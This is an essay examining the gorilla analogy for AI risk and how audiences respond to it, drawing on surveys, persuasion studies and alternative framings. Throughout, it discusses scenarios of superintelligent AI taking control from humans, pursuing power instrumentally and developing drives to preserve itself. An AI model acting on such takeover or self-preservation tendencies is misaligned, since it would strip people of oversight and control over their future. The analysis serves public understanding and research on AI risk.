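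A defender of the comparison can answer that Brock is asking too much of an opening, which only has to raise a question, such as whether something more intelligent than humans could take control from them. The argument that follows has to answer it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a similar view of metaphors in general in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), on his blog Windows on Theory. He uses them in his own teaching and research, and calls them extremely valuable as "intuition pumps", but he distrusts articles claiming that AI is certain to cause some outcome because it is just like something else. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of comparisons for people who explain the subject, similarly warns that audiences may mistake an analogy for the part of the argument on which the conclusion depends.

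This defence works for *Superintelligence*, where several hundred pages follow the gorilla comparison, but not for a podcast clip that ends with it, because listeners hear the question but not the answer. Brock's title, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, is therefore right, and Bostrom and Russell could agree with it. His criticism applies most strongly to people who repeat the comparison without the reasoning behind it.

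Even a listener who accepts that a superintelligence would leave people as helpless as gorillas has no reason to give up yet, because nobody has built one. Cocke quotes Bostrom's line that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "our fate would be sealed". But Cocke's own post is titled *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, and its subtitle suggests that there might be a sensible use for tariffs. Whether or not tariffs would help, people can still try to prevent the outcome through policy, which gorillas can't do. Cocke is only one reader, though, and a more anxious one might conclude from Bostrom's line that it is already too late.

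### The well-protected gorilla

An optimist could take the mountain gorillas' recovery as evidence that the powerful can be kind to the weak, and hope that a superintelligence would look after humans in the same way.

The example shows that kindness is possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a superintelligence would treat us. People have done much less for other gorillas, and they protect these ones partly because tourists pay to see them. It isn't obvious that a superintelligence would get any similar benefit from protecting us.

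Another reply is that humans would lose something even if the machine were kind. The bioethicist Nick Agar made this argument in *Humanity's End* (2010) about radically enhanced humans, not machines. He thought that beings far beyond our comprehension would threaten our autonomy even if they meant us well, because we would still be living under their rule. James Hughes, one of the transhumanists Agar was attacking, spent fifteen years disagreeing with him. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still considers the argument weak against the gradual, democratic enhancement of people, but now thinks it is strong against creating completely alien machine minds.

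On this view, depending on a machine's goodwill is itself the loss, even if the goodwill lasts forever. Russell's statement of the gorilla problem implies something similar, because it is about supremacy and autonomy rather than comfort.

Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might happily live under a wise and reliable machine. People already depend on surgeons and pilots whose work they can't check, and few feel any loss of autonomy. But a patient can usually find another surgeon, or sue, and voters can change the rules for airlines. Gorillas have no such remedies if the people protecting them stop. Whether it would be acceptable to depend on such a machine is therefore partly a question of values and partly a question of whether people could still withdraw their consent.

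### What people might owe the machines

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) uses the second species argument but regrets that it introduces a new kind of mind only as a threat. He wishes there were more room for wonder and for asking the new arrival what it is. He writes that words like "tool" and "competitor" call up power and fear, while "fellow creature" would call up care and respect.

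Carlsmith illustrates this with two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, a filmmaker dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and slowly gains the trust of an octopus, which ends up resting on his chest. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska, talked to them and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but that they were still dangerous. He expects both to be true of some AIs. They may be harder to judge than bears, because developers will have trained them to seem human, and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

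The gorilla comparison makes it easy to overlook what people might owe AI systems. It casts the audience as the weaker party, and people who imagine being weak tend to ask what will happen to them rather than how they ought to behave. But while people are still building and testing AI, they are the stronger party, much as the diver was with the octopus. If any of these systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, people will have obligations to them well before any superintelligence has power over people.

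Hanson is harsher, accusing people who fear AI of "othering" it, treating it as an enemy because it isn't one of us. He expects AIs to resemble us more than the worriers think, because companies will design them to fill human jobs and the law will constrain them as it constrains people. He also expects future humans to drift a long way from our values even without AI, and asks why that doesn't frighten people as much.

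In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith (2024) rejects most of this. He argues that training a machine to fit into the economy doesn't guarantee that it has anything like human values, and that laws may not protect people once machines hold most of the hard power. He also argues that fear of difference isn't always prejudice. If Bob differs from you in wanting to murder your children, it is reasonable to keep him away from them. But Carlsmith shares Hanson's unease about one generation trying to control the values of whoever comes next, and thinks people who work on AI should too.

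The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries about the opposite mistake of seeing a mind where there isn't one. Her 2024 article in *Science*, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, discusses how often people describe AI in words borrowed from human thought, such as "learning" and "neural". According to Neil Selwyn's summary, *AI … Minding Our Language*, she warns that this makes people more comfortable giving software human rights and responsibilities, and using it where humans are essential. Organisations have already replaced human counsellors with chatbots, for instance. She would rather describe AI as a computational exercise in simulating particular tasks. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast *Many Minds*, she discussed seven common metaphors for AI and their influence on law and policy. One of them was "alien intelligence", which is close to the idea of a second species.

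Mitchell and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to, because her examples are mostly products people use now and he writes mostly about machines that may come later. But Mitchell's warning gives a speaker a reason to avoid the word "species", which makes software sound alive, while Carlsmith keeps the word and asks people to think about more than the danger. He is suspicious of anyone who says an AI is "just" a machine or "just" statistics, since he thinks "just" often expresses boredom rather than knowledge.

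### When AI is the gorilla

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reverses the roles by making AI the gorilla. It uses the 800-pound gorilla of the English idiom, which is too big to ignore. That gorilla gets its way because it is strong, whereas strength does Russell's gorillas no good.

Three Harvard researchers think that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap". Legislators and courts treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure because they already have laws for those things. Each analogy fits some of the facts and brings its own rules, and the rules don't fit together. The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows heavily from product safety law. Critics cited in their paper complain that this concentrates obligations at the point where a system enters the market and neglects what happens afterwards.

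Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. When a fraud-detection system flags a customer and the bank freezes the account, the bank is responding to a decision that no person made. A market doesn't qualify, although it affects everyone, because it has no identifiable decision-maker. They stress that their claim is about how AI functions in society. It doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to count as a person, just as a company can own property and be sued without having a mind.

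Their remedy comes from constitutional law. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (power over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They ask how each of the four actors can check the others, much as courts and legislatures do, so that none accumulates too much power. They say the scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

This gorilla is neither a species with drives nor one of two sides. The people in the room also have courts, regulators and votes, so the image doesn't suggest that they are helpless. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues still rely on an analogy, since their model for a mindless actor is the corporation. Courts can fine a company or order it to stop because officials can enforce the order and the company's managers don't want to go to prison. Such methods can easily control a bank's fraud-detection system. They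 might not work on a superintelligence, and Russell's gorillas raise the question of whether any human institution could restrain one.

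## How readers and survey respondents react

Some reviewers of Bostrom and Russell drew different lessons from the same few sentences about apes, and several others ignored those sentences. Researchers have measured how people respond to arguments about AI risk, including the second species argument. But nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the same text with and without the apes, so there is no direct evidence that the image persuades anyone.

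### What reviewers noticed

The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) blogged about *Superintelligence* soon after he started reading it. He took from the preface that the survival of gorillas depends on our goodwill, and asked whether our fate might come to depend on the goodwill of machines. Bostrom had written only that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on gorillas. "Goodwill" suggests that what matters is how the stronger party feels about the weaker one, which is the idea Price had used gorillas to correct. Gleiser did note that some people kill gorillas while others work to preserve them.

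*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes his fears, in their simplest form, as evolutionary: a smarter competitor would unexpectedly outmatch humanity. In its comparison, one primate dominates the planet and the other is "at the edge of annihilation". Khatchadourian presents the apes as losers in a contest, whereas Gleiser, writing about Bostrom within about a year of the profile, presents gorillas as dependents.

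Surprisingly few reviewers of *Human Compatible* mentioned the gorillas. Thomas Hemphill used the gorilla problem to explain the threat from superintelligence. But John Gilbey, in Times Higher Education, wrote of machines that might "out-evolve us" and left the gorillas out. The other critics below who reviewed the book at any length also left them out, except for one who cited Russell's chimpanzees instead.

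The critics' objections suggest why the gorilla image didn't interest them. David Leslie, in a review for *Nature*, was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and thought Russell's account of intelligence was inconsistent. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, admired the writing but thought that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. Robin Hanson, in *Russell's Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, argued that Russell was asking AI researchers for a huge and expensive change without nearly enough reason. He compared it to warning people about nuclear weapons in 1500, when they could have done little of use. The gorilla comparison doesn't address any of these objections, since it assumes that the more intelligent party will arrive and doesn't say when.

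In *AI and forgetting being human*, a review for the Church Times, Vernon worried less that machines would outwit people than that people would come to depend on machines and forget what it means to be human. Vernon didn't mention gorillas, a standard example of dependence, perhaps because depending on humans hasn't made them forget how to live as gorillas.

Russell's writing about apes got its warmest response for a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees either, which is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes this at length and praises Russell for applying common sense to the debate. Alexander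 was already worried about AI, so his approval doesn't show that the passage changes minds. But the passage is a better argument than the gorilla problem, because Kelly had made a general claim, which a single counterexample can refute.

### The AI Impacts polls

The best evidence about ordinary readers comes from AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a September 2024 report on four small polls of the American public. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had summarized ten arguments for AI risk and were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince other people. Grace calls the work small and scrappy, and invites others to do it more carefully.

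About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main poll. They first gave their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or lasting disempowerment. Each participant then read one argument, said whether they understood it, commented on it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

Grace and Young added a control, which brought the number of arguments to eleven. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

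In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so a fairly small number of very high estimates pulled up the mean.

The gap between the 20% and the 15% could be due to chance. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had tossed a coin to decide which way to move, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

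The arguments affected p(doom) in roughly this order:

| Effect on p(doom) | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest rises | Powerful people choose futures that others would hate; AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Next | The second species argument; capable machines pursue the wrong goals; people hand decisions to more competent machines |
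| Small | Nobody understands how AI systems work; AI will have large effects of some kind; AI makes competition fiercer; the control about music |
| Smallest | Experts think there is a risk |

The second species argument ranked in the middle. Grace describes the top three arguments as about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the next three as about bad new agents. People may find it easier to believe in reckless humans than in a rival species, but the poll is weak evidence for this.

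The trouble is the number of people per argument. Dividing 500 participants among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each. If 20% of those 45 raised their estimates, the 95% margin of error on that share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{45}}\approx 0.12,$$

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 32%. For a comparison between two arguments the margin is wider still, at about 17 points. An argument that moved 35% of its readers upward would not be clearly better than one that moved 20%. With ten real arguments to put in order, luck alone would produce a ranking with a top, a middle and a bottom.

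The ratings are even harder to use. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the music control had the third-highest rating, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), as one would sooner expect. Perhaps people rated whether they believed the text, and the claim that AI will make a lot of music is easy to believe. Respondents who call an argument compelling may not mean that it made them more worried. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 while cutting their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

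The answer format probably caused some of the movement in both directions. Participants who used a slider changed their answers more often than those who typed a number or pressed a button, and Grace points out that it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. People who pressed buttons also gave much lower estimates before reading anything. Young suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

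### What counterarguments did

When participants saw objections listed under the argument, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling, which baffled Grace and Young until they removed the objections in later polls and estimates went up overall.

Only 40 people were involved, but a split of 21 to 7 is hard to attribute to chance. However, the comparison is between separate rounds of polling, which may have differed in more than the objections. A reader of the report suggested following each objection with a reply, to find out whether people were responding to what the objection said or just to hearing someone disagree.

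One objection listed under the second species argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually regained some independence. Readers without much background may find this more reassuring than a point about elephants and beetles, because it involves people recovering control from a stronger party.

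Russell and Carlsmith both admit that the gorilla comparison has limits, and an honest speaker would mention them. But if the polls are right, briefly listing the limits without replying to them could leave an audience less worried than it was before the speaker began.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace because people so often use it in public. One of her readers offered a good explanation. The text mentioned 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts give to human extinction, and a participant who had started at 11% or 24% might reasonably take that as a reason to lower their estimate. The second species argument contains no number, so it can't pull high estimates down this way.

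### Did anyone see an ape?

The four steps of Grace and Young's "second species" argument mention humans, "other animal species" and "another 'species'", but not apes. On their web page, however, a photograph above the argument shows an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. The caption contrasts the stick with the tools and structures that people use to control the orangutan, and includes the question of whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans.

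AI Impacts does not say whether poll participants saw the photograph or its caption along with the argument. Either way, the result cannot show what the image of the ape contributed, because the poll tested the reasoning behind the gorilla problem either only with the image or only without it.

The caption may not have helped. *The best lay argument is not a simple English Yud essay*, a post on the forum LessWrong about explaining AI risk to the public, uses it as an example of how to confuse people. Its writer finds it strange to speak of "controlling" juice and an orangutan in the same sentence, and thinks the question about inventing humans is needlessly abstract. The writer would use a chimpanzee instead, because it is a less unusual animal and more closely related to humans, and would ask whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

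Readers of the post disagreed about this. One preferred the original question because it leads straight to the thought that people may be inventing something with the same sort of power over them. Another expected some audiences to call the question silly, since orangutans can't invent humans. A third shared that reaction, writing that orangutans did *not* invent humans and that the evolution of humans from other apes provides roughly no evidence about AI.

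These readers have found two sides of a trade-off. Asking whether apes should have invented humans points to the decision that people now face, but it draws attention to the place where the comparison fits worst. Asking instead whether apes are better off avoids that problem but leaves out the decision. Russell tries to keep the decision while acknowledging the poor fit, by adding in brackets that the gorillas' ancestors created humans "accidentally, to be sure." Another commenter on the post cited that passage from *Human Compatible* as a good example of explaining AI risk in a way that sounds human.

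All of this is opinion from people who know the subject well. The post's writer admits they did not test any of the suggestions rigorously. A drama teacher and trivia host who commented on the post thought that perhaps 10 of the roughly 100 people they regularly meet would understand even the improved explanations if given 20 seconds.

### A test of a different analogy

The closest thing to an experiment on an analogy for AI risk is a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, each of which took about three minutes. One text reported experts' views, another explained that machines may take their goals literally, and a third told a story in which people gradually lose control. The fourth was AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who has to hire adults to run a company but can't judge them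 properly.

After reading, 79% of Wilson's participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Among those who read the analogy, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned. These figures are far higher than the 20% who moved up in the AI Impacts poll, but the two studies asked different questions. Wilson asked people how the reading had affected their concern, and it is easy and polite to say that it had some effect. AI Impacts asked for a number twice and compared the answers. Wilson also didn't test a text on an unrelated subject, so nobody knows how many people would have reported more concern after reading one. A fifth of his participants were friends and family.

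The four texts' scores did not differ by more than chance could explain. On a scale of increased concern, the story about gradual loss of control scored highest at 1.88 and the text about literal goals scored lowest at 1.24. Wilson reports an effect size (Cohen's $f$) of 0.228. In this analysis, $f$ measures how far the four texts differ from one another, so it doesn't support Wilson's conclusion that reading had a moderate impact on concern. With 25 people per text, an $f$ of about 0.18 would be normal even if all four texts were equally effective.

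The study gives no reason to think that an analogy works better or worse than a plain explanation. Even a clear result wouldn't easily apply to the gorilla analogy, because Cotra's child has to choose whom to trust and the gorillas made no such choice. Readers may also feel differently about a child than about an ape.

### What experts made of Russell

Experts may react differently, since many have heard the arguments before. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers. He had emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again.

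The texts were an excerpt from Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's warning about technology in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a *WIRED* article that served as a control. Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They responded similarly to Aschenbrenner's vivid story about the near future and to the *WIRED* article, which doesn't mention existential risk.

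Experts found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. They may have been responding to his reasoning, his prose or his reputation as the co-author of a textbook that many of them had probably used. Field chose the excerpt as a highly respected expert's summary of fears about AI, not to test the ape comparison. Although the experts approved of it, their views did not measurably change, much as in the AI Impacts polls.

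Field found that experts' answers, before they read anything, fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Field describes this second group as thinking of future AIs more as species than as tools. That description is his own, since none of his nine statements mentions a species.

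If he is right, the word "species" may appeal mainly to people who already hold the view it expresses. Someone who regards AI as software will probably reject the comparison, as Bryson and Kime did in 1998. Safety researchers and other academics responded very differently to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics averaged 2.93.

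Field also found that many experts had never come across the reasoning that connects intelligence to a struggle for control. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term is the usual name for Carlsmith's point that more power would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Among experts familiar with it, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

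Field's data don't quite support his conclusion that explaining such concepts should come first when communicating about AI safety. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they work in the field, and many chose the field because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in his sample had come through a single AI safety fellowship. Teaching the term to a sceptical engineer might not change their mind.

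### An evening at Harvard

A live event shifted views much more clearly. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

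The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change sound bigger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people cross a boundary. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 (61%) stayed in the same range. In the AI Impacts poll, a similar share (65%) did not move, but only slightly more participants moved up than down, whereas nearly five times as many did in the Harvard audience.

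Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts is two people, so it may mean nothing. The pattern in the other rows is stronger, and it makes sense that people hearing an argument for the first time have more to learn from it. However, respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Those impressed by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

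The audience was also unusually concerned about AI before the talk. 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to give the speaker's answer, even anonymously. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk on another subject. Soares is also a co-author of the study, as he and Kestin disclose.

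Agreement with the speaker is a poor test of an argument, but the event suggests that an hour of discussion can change what people say more than a short text does. It also suggests that rebuttals need not backfire. Kestin raised objections and Soares answered them, whereas participants in the AI Impacts polls who saw objections got no answers. This difference fits the idea that objections make an argument less persuasive when they go unanswered, but the Harvard event and the online polls differed in too many other ways to be sure.

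Kestin and Soares do not report whether apes came up. The book has only one sentence about real chimpanzees. If Soares used that sentence, it took up a few seconds of an hour of discussion, and the surveys could not detect its effect.

### Experiments on metaphor in general

Psychologists have tested the effects of metaphors about other topics, with mixed results. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to propose tougher policing and less likely to propose social reform. Few thought the metaphor had influenced them. It had an effect when it came early in the report but not when it came at the end.

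If that effect carried over to AI, writers would have reason to put the gorillas first and to choose their animal carefully. But Gerard Steen, W. Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), adding a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no good evidence that the beast or the virus changed which policies people preferred.

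Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since their original study, so the policy options needed new ratings. They found an effect again with updated materials. The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain and shows that a result can depend on what the audience already thinks. Opinion about AI has probably changed much faster than opinion about crime.

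Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that metaphors make messages slightly more persuasive on average. Pradeep Sopory and James Price Dillard, in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), found a correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, or a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations between people who read the metaphor and people who read a literal version. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis also found a small average advantage for metaphorical messages over literal ones.

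The gorilla comparison gives a reason for its conclusion, though an incomplete one, whereas "Crime is a beast" adds colour to a report that makes sense without it. The comparison might therefore have more influence than a typical metaphor, or it might have less, because readers can spot its flaws and argue with it, as the orangutan's critics did.

### How many people a proper test would need

To isolate the apes, a researcher would give two groups the same explanation of AI risk with different openings, one about gorillas and one making the same point without animals. Both groups would then answer the same question. The meta-analyses suggest that any difference would be small, so suppose that it is 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

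$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{d^2}=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570.$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The two groups together would need about 3,140 people, or about 1,600 if the true difference were 0.14 standard deviations.

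The existing studies were much too small to detect anything like this. With the same standards, the smallest differences they could reliably have found between two texts are:

| Study | People per text | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 45 | 0.59 standard deviations |
| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 |
| Field | About 22 | 0.85 |

The figure for Field uses the 87 experts who continued past the reading. Where these studies found no clear difference between texts, they ruled out only very large differences, so a gorilla opening could still be moderately better or worse than the alternatives.

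Even 1,570 people per group might be too few to detect an effect on p(doom). A sample that size can detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 2.5 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess). In the AI Impacts poll, p(doom) rose by an average of only 1.3 points after people read a whole argument, and changing just the first lines might have a smaller effect. Detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take nearly 6,000 people per group.

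Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking for an estimate before and after the reading and adjusting for each person's first answer. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 570 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. But some people will remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

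The test should also measure whether participants understand the danger, as well as how much it worries them. Gleiser and Khatchadourian both remembered the gorillas but came away with different ideas about why a machine might be dangerous. Participants could explain in their own words what the machine would do and why, so that researchers could count how many expected hatred, competition or indifference. An opening that alarmed people slightly less might be better if it left more of them with the right reason.

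A larger survey would be affordable. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on the survey site Prolific, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, 3,140 participants would cost roughly $5,000.

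## How the image compares with other framings

The table compares the gorilla image with the best-known alternatives for explaining AI risk. Each row gives what a listener would probably conclude from the image alone, which isn't always what its inventor believes.

| Framing | What is at stake | What causes the harm | Who is responsible | What remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | A say over the future | A gap in intelligence | Whoever creates the more intelligent party | Not creating it |
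| King Midas | Whatever the wish left out | A badly worded wish | The person who made the wish | Wishing more carefully |
| The paperclip maximizer | Everyone's survival | A trivial goal pursued without limit | Whoever set the goal | Better goals, or limits on pursuing them |
| The arrival of aliens | Control of the Earth | A stronger civilisation | Nobody on Earth | Preparing before they land |
| The tiger cub | The owner's life | The cub growing up | The owner | Giving up the cub, or making sure it never wants to kill |
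| Mother and baby | The baby's welfare | A powerful party that doesn't care | Developers, who have to make it care | Machines that care about people |
| The Center for AI Safety statement | Everyone's survival | Left open | Left open, though "global priority" points to governments | Treating the risk as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Harm to jobs and children | Livelihoods and families | Companies' products and decisions | Companies and lawmakers | Regulation |

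The gorilla image shows vividly what is at stake, since gorillas are a living species with no say over their future. It is much less helpful about remedies, because it places responsibility on the gorillas' ancestors, who could have avoided this outcome only by not having human descendants. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig turn to the story of King Midas for a remedy that lets work on AI continue.

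### Wishes and paperclips

The Midas story is more useful to an engineer than the gorilla image because Midas, unlike the gorillas' ancestors, made a choice and could have made a better one. But it implies that a careful enough wish would have been safe, whereas Russell wants machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

In Russell's version, the person making the wish is the machine's designer. In the extract that Walsh and Osborne present, it could be an ordinary user typing a prompt. AI companies might prefer the second version, because it draws attention to the user's carelessness and away from why a careless prompt can cause a disaster.

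Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer in a 2003 paper as a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. He chose a harmless-sounding goal to show that a machine can be dangerous without wicked aims. Almost any large goal would give it a use for metal, energy and land, which people need too. Price used gorillas to make a similar argument about harm without hostility. The paperclip story explains the conflict more fully because it traces the harm from the machine's goal. Its disadvantage is that nothing like it has ever happened, while readers can check what happened to the gorillas.

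Most retellings of the paperclip example make it another Midas story, in which someone asks for paperclips and gets far too many. Yudkowsky, who also used the example early on, has since said he meant a different failure, in which developers try to give a machine a sensible goal but it ends up with an arbitrary one, such as making tiny shapes that happen to look like paperclips. A better request would have helped in the first case but not in the second, where the developers' mistake was to build a machine whose goals they couldn't set.

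Bostrom argues that intelligence, as he defines it, doesn't determine which goals are worth having. Speakers who start with the paperclip story usually have to explain this straight away, because many people find the story silly and think a machine clever enough to take over the Earth would realise that paperclips are pointless. Starting with gorillas lets speakers put off the explanation, since everyone already knows what humans want from forests.

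### Aliens, a tiger and a mother

Russell's older story about a message from approaching aliens includes a deadline, which the gorilla comparison lacks. The people who receive the message look foolish for failing to prepare because they were warned, whereas gorillas had no warning that humans were coming.

Comparing AI to arriving aliens has a drawback: people don't build aliens and can't redesign them or cancel their visit. A listener is therefore likely to think about defences instead of how companies train their models. The gorilla comparison has the same fault to a lesser degree.

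Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers the image of a tiger cub. In interviews and talks in 2025, he compared people to the owner of a very cute cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The image shows clearly why a product that seems harmless today might be dangerous later, and the owner can still decide what to do while the cub is small. Hinton thinks AI is too useful for people to give up, so they have to make sure it never wants to kill anyone.

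The tiger image leaves out the gap in intelligence that worries Hinton. A tiger is dangerous because of its strength and instincts, and people can keep a fully grown one in a cage because they are cleverer than it is. The image also suggests a sudden violent attack. The gorilla comparison is better in both respects, because it is about a gap in intelligence and doesn't suggest such an attack.

Hinton offered a more hopeful image at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby, and he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

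"Controlled" is too strong a word for a baby's influence on its mother. A baby can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where they live and which doctor they see. Like a mountain gorilla, the baby is well looked after but has no say over its future, although a mother's love is a much more dependable motive than tourists' money. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, and Hinton's comparison gives no reason to think that humans ever would. The comparison offers an answer to the fear that a superintelligence would treat us badly, but the arrangement it describes is the one Agar worries about, in which humans live under another being's rule, however kind.

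Butler's horses, Turing's rats and Bostrom's sparrows would each answer the four questions differently again.

### Familiar dangers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. Kestin and Soares list the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

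The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. That probably helped it gather signatures, since people with different theories could all agree to it, but it leaves readers to rely on the signatories' authority. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that governments should respond with something like the treaties and inspections they already use for other dangers. Viruses and warheads don't have plans, so the comparison doesn't suggest that AI might have plans of its own, which is the part of the problem that the gorilla image illustrates best.

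Warnings about AI's effects on jobs and children don't depend on superintelligence. An employer replaces a clerk with software, or a lonely teenager becomes attached to a chatbot and comes to harm. Listeners can easily see who is responsible and what a law might require. But these warnings don't address the gorilla problem, because people could lose control of their future to a machine even if their jobs were secure and their children safe, or keep control and still be out of work.

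### The 2025 message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should begin with everyday harms. They want the public to press for regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks, and they tested which messages might produce that pressure.

The survey covered 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the best and the worst. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. It also produces a lot of data, because each respondent saw each message about three times ($15\times 4/18\approx 3.3$), for roughly 3,500 viewings per message.

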